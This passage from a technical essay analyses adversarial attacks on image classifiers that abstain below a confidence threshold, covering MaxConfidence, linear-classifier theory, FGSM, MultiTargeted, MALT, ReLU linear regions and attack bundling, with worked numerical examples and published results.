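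Discarding results that the classifier still gets right only partly fixes the problem, because the inner optimiser may have passed over a misclassified input for a correctly classified one with a higher p_j. Maximising p_j only over inputs where j is the predicted class fixes it fully, and MaxConfidence is then optimal at every threshold, ties aside. This condition is easy to impose for a linear classifier, since requiring class j to have a higher logit than every other class gives a set of linear inequalities in x.

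### A single hill for each class

In a linear classifier with several classes, each class has its own weights and constant, so its logit is z_k = w_k·x + b_k. The logarithm of the probability of class j is

log p_j = z_j − log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The logarithm of p_j rises with p_j, so the same input maximises both. The logarithm is easier to work with because it is concave, meaning its slope never increases along any straight line.

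To see this, move the input in a fixed direction d. Each logit changes at a constant rate, r_k = w_k·d. Write r̄ for the average of these rates, weighted by the current probabilities. Differentiating log p_j along the line gives

slope = r_j − r̄,

and differentiating again gives

change in slope = −Σ_k p_k (r_k − r̄)².

The sum is the variance of the rates, which is never negative, so the slope never increases. The slope of the probability p_j itself can increase. With two classes, p_j follows an S-shaped curve, which steepens before it flattens.

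The budget must also be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the search stops at one point while a better point exists elsewhere in the budget. The line between them lies within the budget, and log p_j is higher at its end than at its start. The slope of log p_j never increases along the line, so it must be positive at the start, and the search could have continued in that direction. Every local maximum is therefore a global one. Projected gradient ascent reaches a global maximum from any starting point if the steps are small enough.

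The L1, L2 and L∞ budgets are all convex, and they remain so if every pixel must also stay between 0 and 1. A limit on the number of changed pixels makes the budget non-convex. With a limit of one pixel, for example, the attacker may change pixel 1 or pixel 2, but the image halfway between those two results has changes to both. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives two-dimensional examples of non-convex budgets where, even with a linear classifier, attacking one class at a time can be less likely to find the worst input than a single untargeted attack, depending on the position of the original input.

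### A best direction that changes

The two-class attack had a closed formula, but with more classes the attacker generally needs a search. The gradient of log p_j is

w_j − Σ_k p_k w_k.

With two classes this simplifies to p_y (w_j − w_y), which has the same direction at every input. With three or more, the direction changes with the input because the probabilities in the sum change.

Consider a classifier with a true class and two wrong classes, A and B. The attacker can change two features by δ₁ and δ₂, each by at most 1 in either direction. Measured against the logit of the true class, the wrong logits are

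A: −1 + 3.7δ₁ + 0.5δ₂
B: −2 + 2.8δ₁ + 2.4δ₂.

Before the attack, the true class has a probability of 0.665, A has 0.245 and B has 0.090.

An attack targeting A should raise δ₁, which increases A's score more than either of the other classes' scores. The choice of δ₂ is less clear, because raising it increases A's score relative to the true class's but increases B's even more. At first B's score is too low to matter, so gradient ascent raises δ₂. As δ₁ grows, B's score becomes competitive, and the ascent starts to lower δ₂. It ends at (1, −0.89), where A has probability 0.883. The attack targeting B ends at (0.44, 1), where B has probability 0.556, so MaxConfidence keeps the result for A.

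With a budget of 0.1 instead of 1, the best change towards A is (0.1, 0.1), so δ₂ has the opposite sign to its value at ε = 1. With two classes, a larger budget only moves the best change further along the same line. The best change at ε = 1 also isn't at a corner of the allowed square, so a rule based on the signs of fixed weights couldn't have found it.

Fixed steps add a small error. With steps of 0.1, the ascent eventually alternates between δ₂ = −0.9 and δ₂ = −0.8, but the confidence at both points is within 0.001 of the maximum.

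### Knowing when to stop

Concavity also lets the attacker calculate how much more confidence is available. A concave function never rises above its tangent. If g is the gradient of log p_j at the current point x + δ, then for every input x′ in the budget

log p_j(x′) ≤ log p_j(x + δ) + ε‖g‖_q − g·δ,

where ‖g‖_q is the dual norm from the two-class case. The last two terms together are the most that log p_j could still gain.

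Suppose the attacker in the example stops at the corner (1, −1), where A has a probability of 0.882. The gradient g of log p_A there is (0.380, 0.011). Its L1 norm is 0.391 and g·δ is 0.368, so log p_A can rise by at most 0.023. No allowed change can give A a probability above 0.882 × e^0.023 = 0.903. A defender with a threshold of 0.91 therefore knows, before the search finishes, that no allowed change to this input will make the classifier answer A.

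Repeating this calculation for every wrong class gives a value for η in the failure-rate inequality. With a linear classifier, the evaluator can keep searching until η is as small as desired, which makes the measured failure rate more than a lower bound. This is an advantage over attacks on deep networks, where log p_j may rise above its tangent, so the calculation does not establish a value for η.

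### Why an untargeted attack gets stuck

The usual untargeted attack maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is convex for a linear classifier because log p_y is concave. Gradient ascent on a convex loss can reach different points on the boundary of the allowed perturbations, and the loss is higher at some of these points than at others. Gowal and colleagues point out that where the attack ends therefore depends on where it starts.

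Take another classifier with two wrong classes, and let the attacker choose u and v between −1 and 1. The wrong logits, again measured against the true one, are

A: −1 + 3u + 1.5v
B: −1 + 3u − 1.5v.

At (0, 0), the true class has a probability of 0.576 and each wrong class has 0.212. The slope of the loss is 3(p_A + p_B) in u and 1.5(p_A − p_B) in v. The slope in u is positive and the slope in v is zero, so gradient ascent increases u and leaves v unchanged. A and B stay equal along this path, so the slope in v remains zero. The attack finishes at (1, 0), where A and B each have a probability of 0.47.

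An attack that targets A raises v from the start, because that helps A and hurts B. It reaches (1, 1), where A has a probability of 0.93. A threshold of 0.9 would stop the untargeted attack but not the targeted one.

The untargeted attack also fails to maximise the loss, which is 2.76 at (1, 0) but 3.58 at (1, 1). A random start fixes this. If v starts even slightly above zero, A is ahead of B and the attack raises v to 1. If v starts below zero, the attack ends at (1, −1), where B has confidence 0.93. CleverHans' version of projected gradient descent uses a random start by default, but its Basic Iterative Method starts from the original input and would get stuck at (1, 0).

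Random starts are less reliable when some wrong classes are easier targets than others. Gowal and colleagues describe a linear classifier with one input feature and three classes. Moving the feature in one direction eventually makes a wrong class win, while moving it in the other direction raises the other wrong class's logit relative to the true one, but not enough for that class to win within the budget. From a random start, an attack that maximises the margin (the highest wrong logit minus the true one) goes in the wrong direction half the time, so two attempts succeed with a probability of only 75%. Targeting each wrong class once would be certain to succeed. In a more extreme version of the example, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time.

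They also tested a million random linear classifiers. When an allowed change to the input could make a three-class classifier wrong, the untargeted attack with two random starts found such a change 96.16% of the time. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were reachable and 92.39% when only one was. With more classes, the attack became less effective as the number of reachable wrong classes fell. Gowal and colleagues describe a small number of reachable classes as the hallmark of a good classifier, so the untargeted attack is weakest on the classifiers for which a defender most needs a reliable test. These rates count any change of label as a success, even if the classifier has little confidence in the wrong label.

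### When the loss prefers the wrong point

More random starts help an attacker find the highest loss, but the highest loss may not be what the attacker wants. The classifier with features δ₁ and δ₂ gives these outputs:

| Change (δ₁, δ₂) | True class | A | B | Loss | Result at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.41 | declines |
| (1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 3.91 | declines |
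| (1, −1) | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2.33 | wrong answer |

The highest loss within the budget is at (1, 1), where A and B split the probability. A perfect loss-maximising attack would always end there, so a threshold of 0.8 would stop it. The change (1, −1) leaves the true class with five times as much probability as (1, 1) does, but both it and the slightly better (1, −0.89) that MaxConfidence finds get past the threshold.

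Attacking each class in turn doesn't solve this by itself. Gowal and colleagues' method, MultiTargeted, also makes one attempt per wrong class, but it maximises z_j − z_y, the lead of class j over the true class. They prove that, for a linear classifier and a convex budget, one attempt per wrong class finds an optimal attack. The proof works for the margin because the largest achievable margin is the largest achievable lead of some wrong class.

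In the example, however, the lead of A over the true class is 3.2 at (1, 1) and 2.2 at (1, −1). The lead of B is also highest at (1, 1), so MultiTargeted moves to (1, 1) whichever class it targets. This succeeds against a classifier that must always answer, since its answer there is wrong, but it fails against a confidence threshold of 0.8 because the method does not account for competition between the wrong classes.

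The inner optimiser in MaxConfidence must therefore maximise p_j itself. A targeted attack with the standard cross-entropy loss does this, because it minimises −log p_j when class j is the target. Projected gradient descent in CleverHans uses this loss by default, so users can pass that attack to MaxConfidence without changing the loss.

Stutz and colleagues use a single untargeted attack that, at each step, raises the probability of whichever wrong class currently leads. The best possible result is the same as for MaxConfidence, because maximising over classes and perturbations gives the same value in either order, but the search can commit to a class that doesn't give the highest confidence. Suppose that a single feature u can vary between −1 and 1, and that the logits of wrong classes A and B, measured relative to the true class, are −0.5 + u and −1 − 3u. A leads at u = 0, so the attack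 raises u to 1 and finishes with a probability of 0.62 for A. Lowering u to −1 would have given B a probability of 0.86.

From a random start, the attack makes this mistake about 56% of the time. Stutz and colleagues allow up to 50 restarts, which makes a miss practically impossible in this example. Restarts help less when the most vulnerable class leads in only a tiny part of the budget, because few of them start there. Attacking every class removes the problem but takes more computation.

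### The cost of K − 1 attacks

MaxConfidence runs K − 1 attacks for K classes. With ten digits and 1,000 steps per attack, that comes to 9,000 gradient computations per image. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it comes to 999,000. The attacks are independent, so they can run in parallel. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can also run them in private and submit only the best result, as Goodfellow points out. An attacker who sees the input only moments before acting may not have time to run the attacks.

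Goodfellow notes that an attacker who knows the threshold t and has limited computing time can raise the failure rate over a batch of inputs by concentrating on those still below t. Under MaxConfidence, this attacker can move on to the next image as soon as one wrong class reaches t. An evaluator who wants the whole success-fail curve can't stop early, because an attack stopped at a confidence of 0.80 might have reached 0.99.

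Another way to save time is to attack only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Gowal and colleagues offer this as an option in MultiTargeted. CleverHans' version of DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack, also picks its candidate classes by the classifier's confidence, ten by default. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises the practice. A wrong class with a high logit is close to the true class in score, but the attacker also needs to know how fast a change to the input can close the gap. For a linear classifier, the easiest class to reach has the smallest ratio of the gap to the rate at which it can be closed.

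Minimum-distance attacks on linear classifiers use this ratio. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, describe the optimal L2 attack on a set of linear SVMs, one for each class. The distance to the boundary with class j is (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_j − w_y‖₂. The attacker calculates this distance for every wrong class and moves the input to the nearest boundary. Like MaxConfidence, this attack solves one problem per class, but it chooses the nearest class, which may not be the one that can reach the highest confidence.

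Suppose a linear classifier looks at a 3 and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.5. For simplicity, let each wrong digit's lead over the 3 depend on a separate group of pixels. The speed in this table is the rate at which the gap closes per unit of budget, ‖w_j − w_y‖₁:

| Wrong digit | Gap in logits | Speed | Budget needed to reach the boundary | Highest confidence at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
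| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 4 | 14 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

An attacker who tries only the class with the highest logit picks class 5 and gets a confidence of 0.62. A minimum-distance attacker picks class 8, and even if that attacker continues past the boundary and uses the whole budget, confidence reaches only 0.87. MaxConfidence picks class 9, which starts furthest behind but gains fastest, and is the only one of the three attacks to pass a threshold of 0.9.

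A linear classifier does allow a shortcut that never misses the best class. Class j can't have a higher probability than it would have if the true class were its only rival, so anywhere in the budget

p_j ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m_j)), where m_j = z_j − z_y + ε‖w_j − w_y‖_q

and the logits are those of the original input. This gives a ceiling on confidence for each class without any search. In the example, the ceilings are 0.62 for the 5, 0.88 for the 8 and 0.95 for the 9. The attacker starts with the 9, whose ceiling is highest, and reaches 0.949. Neither of the others can match that, so one attack gives the same answer as three.

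The ceiling depends on the speed being constant throughout the budget. In a deep network, the speed varies between inputs, and a class that looks harmless at the original image may gain quickly a short distance away. An evaluator who skips classes in a deep network saves time but may miss the most confident wrong answer.

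## How far deep networks behave like linear ones

A linear classifier's logits have the same slopes at every input, so a formula or a guaranteed search can find its most confident wrong answer. A deep network's slopes vary between inputs, but the linear results would still be a good guide if the slopes changed little within the attacker's budget. Several theorems suggest that this is often the case. Most of them, however, concern only whether the label changes, and reaching a confidence threshold is harder than changing the label.

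### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the best attack on a linear score with weights w shifts it by ε‖w‖₁. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, this shift equals εmn, so it grows with n even though the budget for each input stays the same.

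A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the average weight size is 0.05 and ε is 8/255, the shift is

3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 = 4.8.

With two classes, this attack lowers the score from +2, where the classifier has a confidence of 0.88 in the correct class, to −2.8, where it has a confidence of 0.94 in the wrong class. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.09 if all the weights have the same size.

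Goodfellow and colleagues expected the same attack to work on deep networks, because engineers choose components such as ReLUs for their nearly linear behaviour, which makes training easier. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the training loss J with its linear approximation at the original image and applies the linear solution:

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x)).

This is a single step of gradient ascent that uses the whole budget. It is exact for logistic regression. They reported these results, where the softmax classifier has no hidden layers and is therefore linear, and the hidden units of a maxout network each output the largest of several linear functions:

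| Classifier | Data | ε | Wrong answers | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 (rescaled) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The last column makes this one of the few early results that bear on confidence thresholds. If wrong answers have an average confidence of 97.6%, at most 24% of them can have a confidence of 0.9 or less, since a larger share would make the average lower. The maxout network's failure rate on MNIST at t = 0.9 was therefore at least 76% of 89.4%, or 68%. FGSM maximises the loss rather than the confidence in a wrong answer, so a maximum-confidence attack could only have raised this rate.

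The success of a one-step attack is limited evidence that deep networks are linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM images, and its error rate under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that attacks with many steps still defeat networks trained this way. If those networks were close to linear over the whole perturbation budget, the extra steps would have added little.

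### Tanay and Griffin's objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the original score w·x also grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the shift and the score grow at the same rate, so adding inputs does not make the attack more likely to change the label.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, with some added noise, and training a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 budget needed to fool them on 99% of the test images rose from 4.6 to 31, but only because there were more pixels; the typical change per pixel stayed at about 0.16.

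They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image is 100×100 pixels, and its left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the right half mid-grey, a change of 0.5 per pixel, or about 16 times a budget of 8/255. A person would also see the result as halfway between the classes.

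Their own explanation is that the decision boundary tilts. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a boundary can separate the classes well while passing very close to both. Suppose one feature is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and a second is always nearly zero. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify ordinary inputs equally well. But an input at (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the first score's boundary and 0.1 from the second's. With an L2 budget of 0.2, the attacker can't change the first classifier's label but can make the second misclassify the input with a confidence of 0.73.

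Vilucchio and colleagues reach a compatible result for high-dimensional linear classifiers. They measure vulnerability as the ratio of the score shift an attacker can cause to the typical spread of scores over ordinary inputs. When two classifiers have the same true accuracy-related alignment and equally long remaining weights, the one with its remaining weights on low-variance directions is more vulnerable because its scores are less spread out.

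Goodfellow and colleagues' argument still works when the weights are unrelated to the image. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, start from the fact that a random weight vector in high dimension is almost at right angles to any fixed input. The terms in w·x mostly cancel, so the score grows only as √n, while the shift in score from an L∞ perturbation grows as n. In the enlarged digits, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and so are their weights, so the terms add up instead of cancelling.

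This debate is about changed labels. Even under Tanay and Griffin's assumptions, more inputs weaken the protection from a confidence threshold, unless training compensates by shrinking the weights. In the earlier example, if ten times as many inputs multiply both the score of +2 and the shift of 4.8 by ten, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is still 0.013 per pixel. But the full attack now ends at −28, where the wrong-class confidence is practically 1. Reaching a threshold of 0.9 then takes 1.1 times the budget needed to reach the boundary, down from 2.1 times.

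### Exactly linear within a region

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is therefore either on or off for a given image. While no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, and every logit has the form

z_k = v_k·x + a_k.

The vectors v_k and constants a_k depend on which units are on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) set out the algebra in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. In a network with N hidden units, the inputs for which the same units are on form a region with at most N flat faces, and the network is affine (linear plus a constant) there. The same holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual connections and average or max pooling.

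If every perturbation within the budget keeps the input inside one linear region, the linear theory applies exactly, including the concavity that lets MaxConfidence find the best attack on each class. Suppose hidden unit i receives the value h_i before its ReLU, with gradient u_i in that region. Switching the unit takes a perturbation of size at least |h_i| / ‖u_i‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures the attack. The linear solution therefore holds for budgets up to the smallest of these values over all hidden units.

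Beyond it, the linear solution can point the wrong way. Consider a two-class network with one input feature, which the attacker changes by u, and three hidden units. The wrong class's lead over the true one is

−3 + 2·max(0, 1 + u) − 5·max(0, u − 0.3) + 6·max(0, −u − 0.2).

| Change u | Wrong-class confidence | Linear prediction from u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
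| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

No unit switches while u is between −0.2 and 0.3, so the linear attack is optimal with a budget of 0.2. With a budget of 1, the linear attack sets u = 1, which makes the network more confident in the right answer. Gradient ascent in small steps does better but stops near u = 0.3, with a confidence of 0.40. The best attack moves u in the opposite direction and reaches a confidence of 0.86.

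In principle, an attacker could find the maximum-confidence attack on any ReLU network exactly, by maximising log p_j over the part of each region within the budget, for each wrong class j, and keeping the best result. Since log p_j is concave on each region, and the part of the region within a convex budget is convex, any local maximum there is also the global maximum for that part. The difficulty is the number of regions, since N units can form up to 2^N activation patterns.

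*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) used these regions to test the linear explanation. Images altered by FGSM lay in different regions from the originals, and the network was significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that these results falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

A network is not exactly linear over the length of an attack that crosses from one linear region into another. But Goodfellow and colleagues rely only on approximate linearity, and crossing into another region may change the gradient very little. An attack on a network with thousands of hidden units could cross hundreds of region boundaries and leave the gradient almost the same. The total change in the gradient is what matters to an attacker, and counting regions doesn't measure it.

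### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also prove that, for almost any input x to a ReLU network, the confidence in some class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by an ever larger number α.

The proof depends on the number of regions being finite. A straight line can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so the line from the origin through x crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one, where every logit is a straight-line function of α. Suppose the logits of three classes in that region are 2α + 1, 1.5α + 4 and −α + 6. At α = 1 the second logit is the largest, but the first has the steepest slope and overtakes it at α = 6. By α = 20 the first is 7 ahead, which gives a confidence of 0.999, and the gap keeps growing with α.

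The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weight vector v_k in any region. If the first two classes shared one, their logits could be 2α + 1 and 2α. The lead would then stay at 1 however large α became, and the confidence would never rise above 0.73. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition. "Almost any" excludes the rare inputs for which two different weight vectors give equal slopes.

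Letting the network decline to classify when its confidence is low doesn't help against these inputs, because its confidence on them exceeds any threshold below 1. By contrast, networks built from RBF units give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data.

The theorem is of very little use, though, to an attacker with a limited perturbation budget, because it gives no upper limit on the α required. If the leading class gains only 0.01 over its nearest rival for each unit of α, α must increase by 220 to go from a tie to a confidence of 0.9. The theorem also doesn't determine which class wins, so brightening an image of a 3 could increase the network's confidence that it is a 3. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

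Their experiments partly fill this gap. They multiplied images of random noise until normally trained networks gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. These changes are large, however. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets 88% of the pixel values to their maximum.

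A separate test did impose a budget, an L∞ limit of 0.3 around each noise image. Within that limit, 200 steps of projected gradient ascent on the confidence raised average confidence to 1.000 on all four datasets, from starting averages between 0.46 and 0.83. This is direct evidence that high-confidence inputs exist close to the noise images. However, any class counted as a success because noise has no true class, while an attacker who starts from a real photograph must avoid the true class.

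### Networks with random weights

A different group of theorems does limit the size of the change. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider the score

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_i ψ(w_i·x),

where the sum runs over k hidden units and ψ is the activation function. The entries of each w_i come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, and each a_i is +1 or −1 at random. The input x has length √d.

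With high probability, f(x) and the length of its gradient are both around 1, whatever the dimension. If the gradient stays nearly constant, a step of length around 1 is enough to change the sign of f(x). This step is small compared with an input of 3,072 values, which has a length of about 55.

The gradient stays nearly constant because the changes from the many random hidden units largely cancel. For a smooth ψ, moving the input a distance of 1 changes the gradient by about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck and colleagues call distances well below √d "mesoscopic" and show that the network is almost linear over them. At distances comparable to √d, the network may be very complicated.

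Their theorem for smooth activations allows any number of hidden units up to nearly exponential in d. The ReLU version requires at least about d log² d units and fewer than exp(d^0.24). They add that for ReLU networks a single direction, Σ a_i w_i, would work for every input, as a single direction does for a two-class linear classifier.

The theorems guarantee only a change of sign, but their argument also applies to confidence. Bubeck and colleagues bound the error of a gradient step by the largest relative change in the gradient along the way. Suppose f(x) = 1, the gradient has length 1, and it changes by at most 0.1 within a distance of 2. If the network were linear, a gradient step of length 2 would lower f to −1. With the changing gradient, f ends between −1.2 and −0.8, and no other change of length 2 can lower it below −1.2. If f is a two-class score, the step gives the wrong class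 a confidence of at least 0.69, while the best possible attack gives it at most 0.77.

By the same reasoning, a stricter threshold of 0.99 wrong-class confidence requires a score of −4.6 and a step of about 5.6, roughly a tenth of the input's length when d = 3,072. In a large enough random network with a smooth activation, a change that is small relative to the input can therefore reach any fixed confidence threshold below 1, and the linear solution is nearly optimal.

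Bartlett and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks with more layers, provided that depth stays fixed as width grows. They prove that one gradient step reverses the sign of the score and leaves it at least as far from zero as before. With two classes, the network is then at least as confident in its new answer as in the original, so a confidence threshold that accepts the original answer would also accept the new one. The size of the step relative to the input shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

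Real networks are much too small for the theorem to apply. The proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, C = 1 and a largest width of 3,072, this minimum already exceeds 10^217 units. Proofs of this kind often use constants larger than necessary, so smaller networks may well behave the same way, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

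Bartlett and colleagues show that when the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and so has no adversarial examples. For two-layer networks, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a broader set of activation functions, but again proves only that the output changes sign.

### What training changes

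Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks, the kind used in practice, stay nearly linear. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) replaces the assumption of random weights with two conditions on the gradient. The gradient's length must be at least β for most inputs, and the gradient must change by at most L per unit of distance.

If the score were linear, the L2 distance to the boundary would be f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. Dohmatob and colleagues show that curvature at most doubles the budget needed, as long as that budget is no larger than β/L. For example, an input with a score of 2 and a gradient of length 10 has a linear distance of 0.2, so a budget of 0.4 is enough to change its label if β/L is at least 0.4.

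The theorem is stated for labels, but it also applies to a two-class confidence threshold t if we add ln(t / (1 − t)) to the score, which doesn't change the gradient. At t = 0.9, the linear distance in the example rises to 0.42 and the sufficient budget to 0.84, if the two conditions still hold on the far side of the boundary.

According to Dohmatob and colleagues, the conditions hold for networks in the "lazy regime", where training barely moves the weights from their random starting values. Many practical networks learn by moving their weights much further.

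*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* proves that a trained two-layer network with a smooth activation is nearly linear, assuming that all the training data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace and that training changes only the first layer. Each training step then adds multiples of training images to the first-layer weights. These images have no component orthogonal to the subspace, so the weights remain random in the orthogonal directions and the argument for random networks applies there.

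Tanay and Griffin expect the boundary to tilt in these directions, which have low variance. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training a network on attacked images, known as adversarial training, removes this tilt. If so, the theorem may explain little about adversarially trained networks, since attacks on them would have to use other directions.

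The MALT paper also measured near-linearity in two such networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. Moving in a random direction within the L∞ budget barely changed the gradient. Moving in an adversarial direction changed it more. The average change was similar in both networks, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values. The paper takes this as a sign of mesoscopic near-linearity. The evidence doesn't fully support that interpretation, because the definition requires the relative change to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, and here it stayed about the same. The two networks also had different designs and budgets.

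### Ranking target classes by gap and slope

The MALT attack (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) tests the linear approximation in a more practical way. ImageNet has 999 possible wrong classes for each image, and attacking all of them takes too long. MALT takes the linear rule for finding the nearest boundary, the smallest ratio of logit gap to slope, and applies it to a deep network with the slopes at the original image:

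1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. For each class j, calculate (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖, where y is the predicted class.
3. Attack the classes with the nine smallest ratios in order, and stop at the first success.

The attacks use the linear approximation only to choose targets. They follow the network's actual gradients using APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically.

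Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, who devised MALT, compared it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack's targeted attacks use the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. In the worst case it needs 9,727 forward and backward passes through the network, against 1,900 for MALT. These are some of the results for adversarially trained networks, with L∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

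| Network | Data | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under MALT | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (Wang) | CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | 38.79% | 3.4× |
| WRN-28-10 (Cui) | CIFAR-100 | 39.18% | 39.18% | 3.4× |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal) | CIFAR-100 | 36.88% | 36.81% | 3.4× |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.90% | 59.84% | 5.2× |
| ConvNeXt-B+ | ImageNet | 56.52% | 56.48% | 5.0× |

MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more for eight of the nine networks tested. The largest gain was 0.07 percentage points, or seven of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. On two of the additional ImageNet images, the successful target classes ranked only 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack's targeted attacks did not include them.

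Most of MALT's speed comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks. A test on Swin-L isolated the effect of the ranking by running APGD on the nine highest-logit classes instead. Accuracy was 59.94%, compared with 59.84% under MALT. The linear ranking puts a vulnerable class first more often, but both lists of nine contain one for nearly every image. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 made no difference.

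Also, the paper derives the ranking for L2 changes, but the experiments use L∞, for which the linear formula divides by the L1 norm of the gradient difference. This can change the ranking. Suppose two classes are both 1.2 behind in logits, with gradient differences of (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2). The boundary with the first class is closer in L2 (0.4 against 0.5), but the boundary with the second is closer in L∞ (0.25 against 0.4).

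Beating AutoAttack doesn't show that an attack is close to optimal. Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack for offering no way to estimate how far an attack is from optimal. They built sets of minimum-distance attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences under L∞ budgets and on 12 of 13 under L2. The L2 attacks used 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

Choosing a target also matters to attackers who can't compute gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes how an attack that only lowers the true class's probability can drift between wrong classes. It proposes committing to one wrong class early in the attack.

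All of these attacks aim for a changed label. As in the earlier linear example with the digits 5, 8 and 9, the class with the smallest ratio may not be the one that can become most confident. For a maximum-confidence attack, the linear theory suggests ranking the classes by

z_j − z_y + ε‖∇z_j − ∇z_y‖_q,

where y is the true class. This is the quantity behind the confidence ceilings for linear classifiers, with gradients in place of weights. For a deep network it is only an estimate, and the 18th- and 52nd-ranked ImageNet classes are a warning against skipping too many. An attacker can use it to decide which classes to try first, but an evaluator who wants a guaranteed limit on confidence needs a proof that covers every input within the budget.

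## Image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On a deep network, an evaluator usually can't confirm that MaxConfidence has found the most confident wrong answer, so experiments are needed to show how well the attack works. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that use a confidence threshold. Simple defences worked well on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

A likely reason is that most pixels in an MNIST digit are almost black or almost white. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only from 0 to 0.3 and lower a white one only from 1 to 0.7. If a network's first layer rounded every pixel to 0 or 1, the later layers would receive nearly the same image before and after the attack, apart from the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. But pixels in a colour photograph take values across the whole range, so even a change of 8/255 can push some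 of them across any cut-off.

Rounding also has zero slope almost everywhere, so a gradient attack on such a network would make no progress even where harmful inputs exist. A good curve on MNIST may therefore reflect a real defence, gradient masking or both, and in any of these cases it is weak evidence about photographs.

### Keeping the best attack on each image

Attack bundling is Goodfellow's name for keeping the best of several attacks on each image. Researchers more often compute a failure rate for each attack and report the highest, but that rate can be far too low. In the earlier two-image example, it would be 50% instead of 100%. With ten images and ten attacks that each fool the network on a different image, it would be 10% instead of 100%, and the gap widens as more such images and attacks are added.

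The same thing happens at each confidence threshold. Suppose two attacks reach these wrong-class confidences on four images:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
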